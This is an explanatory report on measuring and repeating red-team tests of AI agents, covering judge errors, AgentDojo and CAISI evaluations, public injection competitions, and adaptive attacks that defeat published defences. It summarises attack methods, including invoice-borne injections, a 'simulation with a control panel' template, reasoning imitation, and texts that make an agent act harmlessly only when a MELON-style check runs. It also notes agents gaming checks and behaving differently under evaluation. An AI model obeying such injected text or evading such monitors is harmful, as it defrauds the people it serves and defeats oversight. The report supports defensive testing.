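If *b* cases worked only on the old release and *c* only on the new one, the standard error of the difference across *n* cases is √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n*. In the left column, 11 of the 12 cases that changed got worse. If changed cases were equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least that uneven would happen in about 0.6% of comparisons, so the update probably weakened the assistant. In the right column, pairing adds almost no precision because the two releases have little in common.

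The pairs also let the team read the logs of the 11 attacks that started working and look for a common cause, such as a new tool.

Single runs weaken both calculations, because a case's result may change even when the system hasn't. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible, and they suggest averaging over successive runs. The team could run every case ten times on each release and compare the rates case by case. But ten runs of 20 cases, or 200 rewordings of one invoice, provide less evidence than 200 different cases. Intervals that treat such runs as separate cases will be too narrow.

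Two rates that measure different things can't be compared, even with intervals. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They ask for a threat model that states what counts as success, which attacker goals the cases represent, and what the attacker may do. If the team gave the attacker five attempts per case last time and ten this time, it changed what the attacker may do, so the two results aren't comparable.

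### Errors by the judge

A judge decides whether an attack succeeded. It can be a person or a program that reads the bank simulator's ledger, but in most published work on jailbreaks and prompt injection it is another model. Such judges make two kinds of error. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average:

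Measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

False positives distort the measured success rate most when attacks rarely work, because there are more failures to misjudge. Suppose the true rate is 6% on both releases of the office assistant, and the judge catches 90% of successes. If it wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes on the old release and 6% on the new one, the measured rates are 6.3% and 11.0%. The judge's errors alone would then produce the rise from 12 to 22 successes, even though the assistant is no less safe. The judge could make more of these errors simply because the new model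 describes a suspicious request at length before declining it. Pairing the cases wouldn't reveal the problem.

If the team labels a sample of results from each release by hand, it can estimate both error rates and correct the measured figure:

True rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the new release, this gives (0.11 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.06), or about 6%.

Errors of this size are common. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models were rarely wrong when they flagged an answer, but they found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether the same set of answers is rated dangerous or nearly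 safe.

Gao also tried to fool the judges by adding harmless framing around harmful text. The framing changed each chat model's verdict in 57% to 100% of cases, and a one-sentence refusal at the start was often enough. An agent can produce the same pattern when it writes that it can't approve a payment and then makes the payment anyway.

A team should validate its judge again whenever it changes the model or the attack method. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers from different models and attacks, and many performed close to random guessing. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls an answer harmful didn't solve this. Attacks can distort a model's language, and a judge that does well on ordinary harmful text may do poorly on the distorted text.

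The choice of judge matters even more when the judge also guides the attack. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), one attack on Qwen2-7B-Instruct had a success rate of 6% with one judge and 88% with another. These were separate runs, so the gap includes the judge's effect on both the search and the score. The paper's more cautious scoring method reduced the disagreement between judges but still left gaps of 12 to 28 percentage points.

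All of this research concerns harmful text. In agent tests, a record such as the simulator's ledger can often replace the model judge. Where no such record exists, the details of the judge are worth checking. In *T-MAP*, the automated search described earlier, DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote and judged the attacks. A second judge from another model family would show how much the 57.8% result depends on the choice of judge.

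Programs that check actions can have faults too, and an agent may find a way to satisfy the check without doing the task. To deal with this kind of cheating, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, advises evaluators to close loopholes in the tasks and review transcripts with the help of AI tools. For the office assistant, the team could read the transcripts of all the successes and a random sample of the failures.

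### AgentDojo and the January 2025 evaluation

Even a test that is scored perfectly can give a false picture if its attacks are old. The clearest demonstration used AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich that many later tests build on. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messages and banking. In each test case, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and a tool returns data containing an attacker's instructions. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes the benchmark as a measure of both usefulness and resistance to attack.

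In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks much better than its predecessor had. The strongest of those attacks succeeded against the newer model 11% of the time.

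The institute then worked with red teamers from its British counterpart to write attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the examples used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, though nobody had designed them for those settings.

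The model was the same in both measurements. A company that reran only the standard attacks would have seen a marked improvement over the previous model and could have missed most of the remaining risk.

The evaluation also measured the effect of repeated attempts on five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. Some of the attacks must have had almost no chance of working however often the testers repeated them, because if every attack had an independent 57% chance each time, 25 attempts would practically always succeed.

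CAISI also repaired several of AgentDojo's test cases and added new ones in which the attacker tries to run a program on the user's computer, steal files in bulk or send personalised phishing emails. The agent often followed the attacker's instructions in these new cases too. The percentages come from one model that is now two years old, but the problem with the standard attacks would arise for any model whose developer had seen them.

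### What CAISI has published since

CAISI has continued to test models for hijacking, and three of its later publications are useful for the way they measure it.

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than leading US models. Readers can't tell from this ratio alone how often the attacks worked. It would be the same whether the rates were 6% and 0.5% or 60% and 5%, and a company choosing a model would treat these cases very differently.

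CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and those differences are more useful to a buyer than the fact that every model was breached, because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. If each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, at least one of 19,000 independent attempts would succeed about 85% of the time.

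Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but seldom the other way round. Red teams can therefore build a test set from attacks that defeated the most robust model available, since these are the most likely to work on other models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) used HijackEval, a private benchmark that simulates an office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. The benchmark tests models in two ways.

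The first test uses 31 attacks that anyone can find online. For each model, malicious task and type of document, CAISI chooses the attack that works best on one set of cases and reports its success rate on another. Using the same cases for both would inflate the result. If 31 attacks each had a true success rate of 5% and a team tried each on 20 cases, the best one would usually succeed three or four times by chance, and the team would report 15 or 20%.

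None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. In the other test, an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, and CAISI plotted the success rate of the best attack so far against the number of candidate attacks tried. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the US closed models. The public attacks alone would not have revealed this weakness.

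The search covered one malicious task and one type of document, so it provides little evidence about other attacks. CAISI also tested the US models with their developers' extra safeguards and the open-weight models without any. This fairly compares what a customer would get by default, but it doesn't separate the effect of the models from that of the safeguards.

### Regression suites and fresh searches

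A regression suite is a set of past test cases that a team reruns after each change. It loses value over time for the same reason AgentDojo's standard attacks did. Developers fix the cases they know about, sometimes by blocking one wording without removing the weakness, and attackers adopt new methods. The company also adds tools and permissions that the old cases don't cover. If the payments agent gains the power to change suppliers' records, a suite written before that change can pass in full without testing the new power.

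In a fresh search, testers look by hand or with a program for attacks that work on the current system. This measures something different from what the suite measures.

| | Regression suite | Fresh search |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Have old weaknesses come back? | Can an attacker with this much effort find a way in now? |
| What stays fixed | The cases, starting states and success rules | The budget, the rules and the attacker's access |
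| Meaning of a success | A known attack works on this release | The system has a weakness that may be old or new |
| Meaning of no success | These attacks failed in these runs | The search found nothing within its budget |
| Main source of error | Developers have fixed the cases but not the cause | The attackers or their tools have improved since last time |

If no attack succeeds in 200 independent cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence (roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). This limit applies only to attacks like those in the suite.

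Fresh searches are hard to compare over time because the attacker changes along with the target. A search in October may do better than one in March because the target has become weaker or because the attacking model has improved. The team can separate these explanations by keeping the old release and running both kinds of test on both releases. The figures below are invented.

| | Old release | New release |
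|---|---|---|
| Old regression suite | 11% | 2% |
| Fresh search, same budget on each release | 40% | 38% |

The developers have fixed most of the known cases, but the new release is barely harder to attack. If the team had run only the suite, it would have reported a large improvement. If it had compared the results of this month's fresh search on the new release with those of last year's suite on the old one, it would have reported that attacks now succeed more than three times as often.

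Search results also depend partly on luck, so one run on each release isn't enough. CAISI ran its search five times on each model and reported the median and interquartile range. It also counted the attacks tried, a rough measure of the effort a break-in takes. A result such as "half the searches found a working attack within 40 tries" is more useful to a company than "the search succeeded".

When a team adds successful new attacks to the regression suite, it can hide some of them from the developers. If the attack success rate falls on the cases the developers have seen but not on the hidden ones, the fixes probably block only particular wordings.

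### Harm and usefulness

An overall success rate gives every task equal weight, regardless of how much harm it could do. The 57% average in CAISI's January 2025 evaluation covered five malicious tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to copying the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Some tasks succeeded much more often than others. Running a malicious program was both likely to succeed and very harmful, while bulk data theft had a low success rate but could still do great damage.

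The average can improve while the system becomes more dangerous. Suppose the old office assistant sends a harmless email in 20 of 100 cases and makes no fraudulent payments in 100 others, for an average of 10%. The new release sends the email in 4 cases and makes the payment in 6. The average has halved to 5%, even though the assistant now makes fraudulent payments that lose the company money.

If a harm can be priced, the team can multiply the attack's success rate by the loss. At a rate of 6%, a false invoice for €480 costs the company about €29 per attempt on average. A leaked salary review has no obvious price, and scoring it from 1 to 5 would only give the appearance of one. It is usually better to report the success rate for each kind of harm separately and set a limit on the rate for the worst kind.

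The choice of test cases also affects what the rate means. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier benchmark had labelled as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Only one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. Answering the two acceptable requests would still have worsened a model's safety score. Agent tests have the same problem if they count every unexpected email as an attack.

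The control run with a genuine invoice shows whether the assistant still pays when nobody is attacking it. The team also needs to record whether the user's own task succeeds during an attack. For an employee who asks the assistant to pay a genuine invoice while a false one is in the inbox, there are four outcomes:

| | False invoice not paid | False invoice paid |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine invoice paid** | Secure and useful | The attack worked, and the employee may notice nothing |
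| **Genuine invoice not paid** | The attack failed but disrupted the work | The attack worked and the task failed |

Usefulness under attack is the share of runs in the top left cell. The team should compare it with the success rate on the same tasks without an attack. A filter that cuts successful attacks from 11% to 2% may not be worth having if it also stops a third of genuine payments, because employees will look for ways around it.

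### Time to detection and containment

The damage from a successful attack depends on how long it goes on. Time to detection runs from the attacker's first success until a person or monitoring program raises an alarm. Time to containment runs from the same moment until the attacker can do no more harm, for example because the company has stopped the agent, cancelled its keys and removed any planted text from memory. The team has to decide in advance what counts as the first success. In a delayed attack, the time to detection could be a month if counted from the day a false account number entered the agent's memory, but a minute if counted from the payment to that account.

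Employees can't be relied on to notice a hijacked agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the 13-model competition, describes hijacks that stay hidden from the user. A test of detection should therefore use the company's normal alarms and staff, and the people who watch the alarms shouldn't know when it will happen.

The average detection time is misleading if it leaves out undetected attacks. Suppose 20 attacks succeed in a one-day test, and the company detects 12 of them, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 10, 30, 50 and 90 minutes. The median detection time for those 12 is 4 minutes, but leaving out the eight attacks that went undetected all day rewards the company for missing them. If the team treats their detection times as longer than the other 12, the median for all 20 attacks is 40 minutes. The team should also report that the company missed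 40% of the attacks.

Whether 40 minutes is good enough depends on the action. The bank may complete a payment in seconds, so an alarm four minutes later can at best help recover the money. A false account number in memory does no harm until the next invoice arrives, which leaves time to remove it. For payments, the team may learn more from the share of attacks that a control stops before the money leaves. For memory attacks, it should restart the assistant after containment and repeat the ordinary request, in case a copy of the planted text survived.

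## What repeated testing has found and whether agents improve

Companies test agents repeatedly, hoping to make them safer. This requires that testing finds weaknesses, that fixes work when testers return, and that agents then do less harm in use. Plenty of evidence shows that testing finds weaknesses. Fixes often hold against attacks the developers already know, but new attacks tend to get through. Published tests provide almost no evidence about harm in use.

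### Microsoft's year of engagements

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacked deployed agents for twelve months before it revised its taxonomy. The team got in most reliably through injections in outside content, often combined with memory poisoning, and the safeguard it defeated most consistently was human approval. In several engagements, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human action beyond starting the agent.

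These findings are valuable because they come from real products, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't list the systems or give any counts. Its "high frequency" could mean 8 systems out of 10 or 80 out of 400.

If Microsoft reports "moderate frequency" in 2027, the agents may have improved, or the team may have tested different ones. The announcement also leaves out how many of the weaknesses developers fixed and whether the same attacks failed afterwards. It is good evidence that testing finds flaws, but it can't show whether agents are improving.

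### Two public competitions

Public competitions provide the missing counts. In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran the competition that Zou and colleagues describe, with the UK's AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. The target agents had simulated tools and written policies, and participants tried to make the agents leak private information, adopt forbidden goals, produce prohibited content or take forbidden actions. Automated judges scored the attempts, and the institute's experts could review appeals.

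Participants got all 22 models to show every type of bad behaviour they were asked to elicit. They succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions, each of which could include many attempts. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions (36.8% against 4.2%), which would include a fraudulent payment. Participants chose their own methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the result agrees with Microsoft's experience.

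Gray Swan then started a recurring competition that covers only indirect injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes the first round, the 13-model contest of late 2025 that CAISI also reported on. More rounds followed in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection.

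| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| What counted as a success | The agent broke its policy, after a direct or indirect attack | In most scenarios, the agent took a harmful action after an indirect attack and its final answer hid this from the user |

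The two success rates are almost the same, but they don't show that agents stayed equally vulnerable. The later competition used different models and scenarios. It usually required the attack to stay hidden, which makes success harder, but it also let participants see the whole conversation before writing an attack, which makes success easier. The totals don't show how much each difference mattered.

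Results from later rounds will also be hard to compare because Gray Swan plans new scenarios and newer models for each one. This keeps the competition relevant, but a lower attack success rate could mean either that models resist attacks better or that the scenarios are harder. Including one old model in every round would help separate the two.

In the late 2025 round, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, even for the most robust models, and participants never seemed to run out of attacks. Part of this growth came from reuse, because the organisers removed exact duplicates but a participant could change a few words of a successful attack and count it again. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

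Some of the methods were also old. Zou and colleagues had listed one of them, text that imitates a model's own reasoning, among the common attacks of spring 2025. In late 2025 this method had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the organisers identified, at 4.3%, so publishing it had not made it useless within half a year. Most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off, and the method may work differently when it is on.

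### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did

In the late 2025 round, attacks succeeded noticeably less often against Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models than against other families. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeding, compared with 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Both companies helped design the scenarios, which might have given them an advantage, but Amazon and Meta also helped and their models did worse. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced a similar number of attackers, so the difference probably isn't due to reputation or uneven effort.

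The companies also receive the attacks on their own models and can train the next versions to resist them. But the competition's results compare different models at one time, so they can't show how much any company's fixes have helped.

### Old attacks on newer models

Measuring improvement requires running the same test on older and newer models. Zou and colleagues made this possible by collecting 4,700 successful attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART), which they ran on 19 models. The attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours with one attempt, depending on the model, and nearly all of them with ten attempts on most models.

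The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't part of the competition. Zou and colleagues compared the models by release date and found only limited progress in robustness. More capable models weren't consistently safer. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates.

The next competition had more encouraging results. Its organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more robust in the competition than the older Nova 1 Premier.

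The Gemini comparison favours the newer model, because the set includes attacks that participants had developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none that they had developed on Gemini 3 Pro. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter:

1. The organisers took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 of the 2,679 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. At 45%, about 1,206 attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If all 369 of its own attacks were among them, 837 of the other 2,310 worked, or about 36%.
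3. At 16%, about 429 attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro. Even if none of these came from the 369, the rate on the other 2,310 would be about 19%.

The newer model therefore did much better even under the least favourable assumptions. But the attacks were old, and nobody had adapted them to Gemini 3 Pro.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* contains a harder test, in which the attack comes from a dishonest user instead of a hidden injection. A second model plays the user, starts with a legitimate request, and then works towards a harmful goal over at most 15 turns, changing its approach after each reply. Reflection ran ten conversations in each of about 110 scenarios. The table shows how often three pairs of older and newer models went along with the harmful goal. It also gives their results on a fixed test, in which each model continued a prepared record from the point where the next step would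 be unsafe.

| Older and newer model | Fixed test | Adaptive user |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, V4.1 Flash | 0.6%, 0.0% | 52.7%, 4.4% |
| GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | 0.0%, 0.0% | 21.0%, 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6, K3 | 0.0%, 0.0% | 23.3%, 7.0% |

All three newer models resisted the adaptive user much better than the older ones. Reflection competes with their developers, so it had little reason to overstate the improvement. The fixed test missed nearly all of it because the older models had already scored almost perfectly, which shows that a fixed test can hide progress as well as exaggerate it.

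This is probably the best evidence here that newer agents can be safer under pressure, although the attacker had only 15 turns, the tools were simulated, and a model judged the results. The figures also don't show why the newer models did better. Their developers may have fixed weaknesses that red teams found, or changed the training in some other way.

### How Google and Reflection test and fix their models

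Google and Reflection have both described parts of their testing loops. Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system that continually attacks Gemini because it considers searching for weaknesses by hand too slow when models change quickly.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind evaluates the robustness of its Gemini models and what it has learned.

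Google DeepMind reports that simple defences did well against basic attacks that didn't adapt. This shows that a fix can work against known attacks, but not how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

Reflection had outside testers attack its Beam model throughout development and added their successful attacks to the model's training. To counter hidden instructions, it wrote a short policy telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any instructions in them. It then ran a fixed attack with and without the policy, in tests based on AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. The table shows the attack success rates for three of the eleven models it tested.

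| Model | AgentDojo version: without, with policy | AgentDyn version: without, with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1%, 0.3% | 3.6%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5%, 5.2% | 38.6%, 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4%, 1.1% | 45.4%, 4.6% |

The policy had little effect on how many of the user's tasks Beam completed when there was no attack. Beam completed 1 percentage point fewer in one test and 1.7 points more in the other, a difference of about one task in each. That makes the policy worth having, but Reflection acknowledges that it tested the policy against only one attack, which didn't adapt to the model or the policy.

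Beam did much worse against an adaptive search. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Individual attempts with hidden instructions rarely worked, but the search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan ran Beam in different agent software, so this test doesn't show how well Reflection's policy would have worked.

A saved attack can also fail a retest by chance. When the organisers of the late 2025 competition reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although nobody had fixed anything. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If an attack works half the time, it has a 50% chance of failing a single retest after a fix that does nothing. The chance that it fails all of five independent retests is about 3%.

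### What happens when attacks adapt to a defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against old attacks, or against automated attacks that weren't designed to beat the specific defence.

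Nasr and colleagues instead wrote attacks for each defence. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored them against the defended model and used the best ones to write the next batch. For some defences, they used a genetic search in which a language model rewrote promising attacks. For others, they trained the attacking model on the scores, or calculated which changes of wording would help. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

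| Defences | How they are meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Added text reminds the model what to do or what to trust | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | The model trains on examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate program looks for malicious text | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
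| Data Sentinel, MELON | A hidden check tests whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 76–95% for MELON |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and Meta SecAlign let through 2%. Marking text and repeating the user's request had also worked well in Lee and Tiwari's tests on self-copying prompts. The new results make it more likely that those defences would also fail against an attacker who had time to study them.

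Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. One got past Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, by claiming that company policy required extra steps before the agent could continue. The repetition didn't help because the agent treated those steps as part of the request. Against the office assistant, a note saying that the supplier's account must be "updated" before payment could work the same way.

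Attacks on the defence MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent twice, and on the second run it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the instruction to make that call probably came from the tools' output. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know this. When the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, the search found texts that told the agent to behave harmlessly if it was only writing a summary, and the rate rose to 95%.

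Human attackers did even better, succeeding in all of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because it sets the combined efforts of many people against one search. But it suggests that a company shouldn't assume its agent is safe just because an automated search found no successful attack.

Nasr and colleagues point out that the percentages for different defences aren't comparable, because they used each defence's original benchmark where possible. They also tested mostly published defences with particular models, not whole products with permission checks and payment limits, so their results don't mean that an attacker could steal money from 95% of protected agents. The results do show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence of security, even when the developers measured it honestly.

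### Does it help to make attacks harder?

A defence that can't stop every attack may still be useful if it makes attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They accept that detectors can block some unsophisticated attacks and recommend using detectors as a limited part of a wider defence.

Their study also doesn't measure how much time or computing power it takes to break each defence. They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A defence that takes an expert two weeks to break would look the same in their results as one that takes ten minutes.

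If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need roughly 12 attempts on average at Gemini 2.5 Pro's competition rate of 8.5%, but about 200 at Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%. A fraudster who sends the office assistant 200 strange invoices will probably attract attention, while 12 might go unnoticed.

However, the fraudster may not need to practise on the company's own system. Anyone can buy access to the same commercial model, build a similar assistant and try thousands of invoices in private. Attacks that work on a robust model also tend to work on weaker ones. In the competition, attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

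A more robust model makes a good attack harder to find, but the attacker has to find it only once and can then use it on many companies. Even 200 attempts are few for an automated search, since Shade makes that many in a single scenario.

Making attacks harder helps most when the attacker can't rehearse. The competitors could read the whole conversation and knew which tool call they needed, but an outsider would have to guess much of this. A company can also add controls that don't depend on the model, such as code that allows payments only to approved accounts. A fraudster can't get past that check by rewording an invoice, even with practice.

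### Does harm in use fall?

None of these studies measures whether agents do less harm after repeated testing. The organisers of the late 2025 competition warn against treating their success rates as measures of security in deployment. Their attackers knew more than most real attackers would, so the rates probably overstate how often a single real attempt would succeed. But each attacker had only one turn with the agent, and a real attacker may be able to build up an attack over several turns.

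Harm also depends on how many attacks an agent faces and what it is allowed to do. Suppose the office assistant receives 10 malicious invoices a year and 5% of them succeed, which makes one fraudulent payment every two years on average. If a new model cuts the success rate to 1% but fraudsters send 100 invoices a year, the average rises to one fraudulent payment a year, twice as many as before. Giving the assistant permission to make larger payments would increase the losses further.

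Incident reports alone can't show whether agents are improving either. Their number may rise because more companies use agents or because companies get better at noticing attacks. It may also stay low because the attacks are well hidden, as most successful attacks in the late 2025 competition had to be.

Testing finished products is closer to real use than testing models in simulated scenarios. Microsoft tests finished products in its red-teaming engagements, and Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week public contest in which people attack production agent software for prizes. But these tests measure what skilled people can do when invited to attack, not how often criminals try or how much they steal.

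A company would need records from normal operation to find out whether harm has fallen. The owner of the office assistant could count payments to unapproved accounts per 1,000 invoices before and after a round of fixes, and record how much money the company lost. It would also need to check a random sample of payments by hand, because employees may not notice a hijacked assistant.

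## How often agentic systems are red-teamed

After a company fixes a weakness in its agents, it still has to decide when to test them again. It can test on a schedule, such as every quarter, after an incident or a change to a model, tool or permission, or continuously, with a program that keeps running attacks. Guidance for companies recommends frequent testing but rarely gives an interval, and there is little reliable evidence of what companies do.

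### Calendar, event and continuous testing

Calendar testing is easy to plan and can catch unannounced changes, but a new weakness goes untested until the next scheduled date. If a change introduces a weakness on a random day, the next quarterly test comes about 45 days later on average, and the next annual test about six months later.

Event testing shortens the wait, but only if the team hears about the change. The office assistant's owner controls the assistant's instructions and permissions, but another company runs the supplier-lookup tool and may alter it without notice. Risk can also build up without any obvious event. In the procurement example in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, the organisation checks the agent's permissions only at first deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on that agent's output, so a later compromise does more damage.

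"Continuous" red-teaming can mean running fixed attacks daily, running attacks before every release, or continually searching for new attacks. Testing with fixed attacks reveals little about how a system will handle new ones, as the AgentDojo results showed.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a team investigates any result that chance alone would produce 5% of the time, a daily test of an unchanged system would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Repeating the test after each such result, and investigating only if it recurs, would cut this to about one a year.

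The six-agency guidance warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and recommends varying when tests happen and whether other agents are present. For the office assistant, the team could place some test invoices among a normal day's simulated mail instead of always using an otherwise empty inbox.

### Which changes call for which test

Some changes require only a rerun of the regression suite, while others require a new search for attacks, usually because attackers have gained options that the old cases don't cover. The table applies this distinction to the office assistant.

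| Change | Rerun old cases? | Search for new attacks? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer rewords the mail agent's instructions | Yes | Only if results get worse | The attacker has the same options, but the agent may respond differently |
| The company raises the approval limit from €500 to €1,000 | Yes, with larger invoices | No | Invoices for €480 don't test the new limit |
| Researchers publish a new kind of memory attack | No | Yes | The assistant is the same, but attackers have a new method |
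| A fraudster gets a false invoice paid | No | Yes | The team needs to find variants before developers write a fix |
| Developers fix a weakness | Yes | Yes, aimed at the fix | The fix may block only one wording, or break something else |
| The company changes the orchestrator's model | Yes | Yes | Old attacks may work again, and new ones may suit the new model |
| The payments agent gains the power to edit suppliers' records | Yes | Yes | No old case uses this power |
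| The company replaces the supplier-lookup tool | Yes | Yes | Outside text now enters by a new route |
| Nothing known has changed for three months | Yes | Yes | An outside service may have changed, and attackers may have improved |

Teams should also test permission changes without restarting the system, by withdrawing a permission while the agent is running and checking that the agent can no longer use it. In another of the guidance's examples, a customer-support agent decides at start-up what a third-party scheduling component may do, and keeps relying on that decision after an attacker has compromised the component. A team that restarts the system before every test would miss this problem.

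### How many runs a year of testing takes

The number of runs depends on how large the test suite is and how often the system changes. The figures here are invented, but they show which choices matter.

Suppose the regression suite has 200 attack cases and 50 ordinary tasks, and the team runs each five times. A full rerun takes 250 × 5 = 1,250 runs. The team runs a new search five separate times at an entry point, with up to 200 attempts each time, for at most 1,000 runs per entry point. After a major change, the team reruns the suite and searches at two entry points, the mail agent and the file agent, which takes up to 1,250 + 2 × 1,000 = 3,250 runs.

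| Occasion | Times a year | Runs each time | Runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 4 | 3,250 | 13,000 |
| New tool or permission | 3 | 3,250 | 9,750 |
| New wording of instructions | 12 | 1,250 | 15,000 |
| Incident or newly published attack | 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Fix for a weakness | 6 | 2,250 | 13,500 |
| Quarterly test | 4 | 3,250 | 13,000 |
| **Total** | **35** | | **70,250** |

At €0.20 per run, this would cost about €14,000 a year in model use. Reading 1% of the transcripts, at five minutes each, would take a person nearly 60 hours. Writing new cases and investigating successful attacks would probably take much longer.

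Running the full suite every day would take 456,250 runs a year, about six and a half times as many, and would include no search for new attacks. Running the 50 most important cases once a day would take 18,250. That seems a better use of continuous testing for a small team, as long as the team still runs larger tests after major changes.

The team could also save 10,000 runs a year by combining changes and releasing new wording once a quarter instead of once a month. But when a result got worse, it would be harder to tell which change caused it.

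Five runs per case is a compromise, because an attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing in all five. For attacks that could move money, the team may want 20 or 50 runs.

### What guidance, law and insurers require

The Cloud Security Alliance takes the strongest position on frequency, writing in the 2025 announcement of its guide that red-teaming "must become a continuous function". It wants security teams to test whole workflows and the dependencies between agents, as well as the model alone. The announcement gives no interval and doesn't define "continuous", so a company could claim to comply with anything from a nightly script to a permanent red team.

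The six-agency guidance recommends that developers red-team an agent in an isolated environment before it goes into production, and evaluate its capabilities continuously during development. Companies that operate agents should regularly assess their security, including through penetration tests and red-team exercises aimed specifically at how agents behave. They should also regularly check whether an agent can get round its safeguards, such as input filters and human approval.

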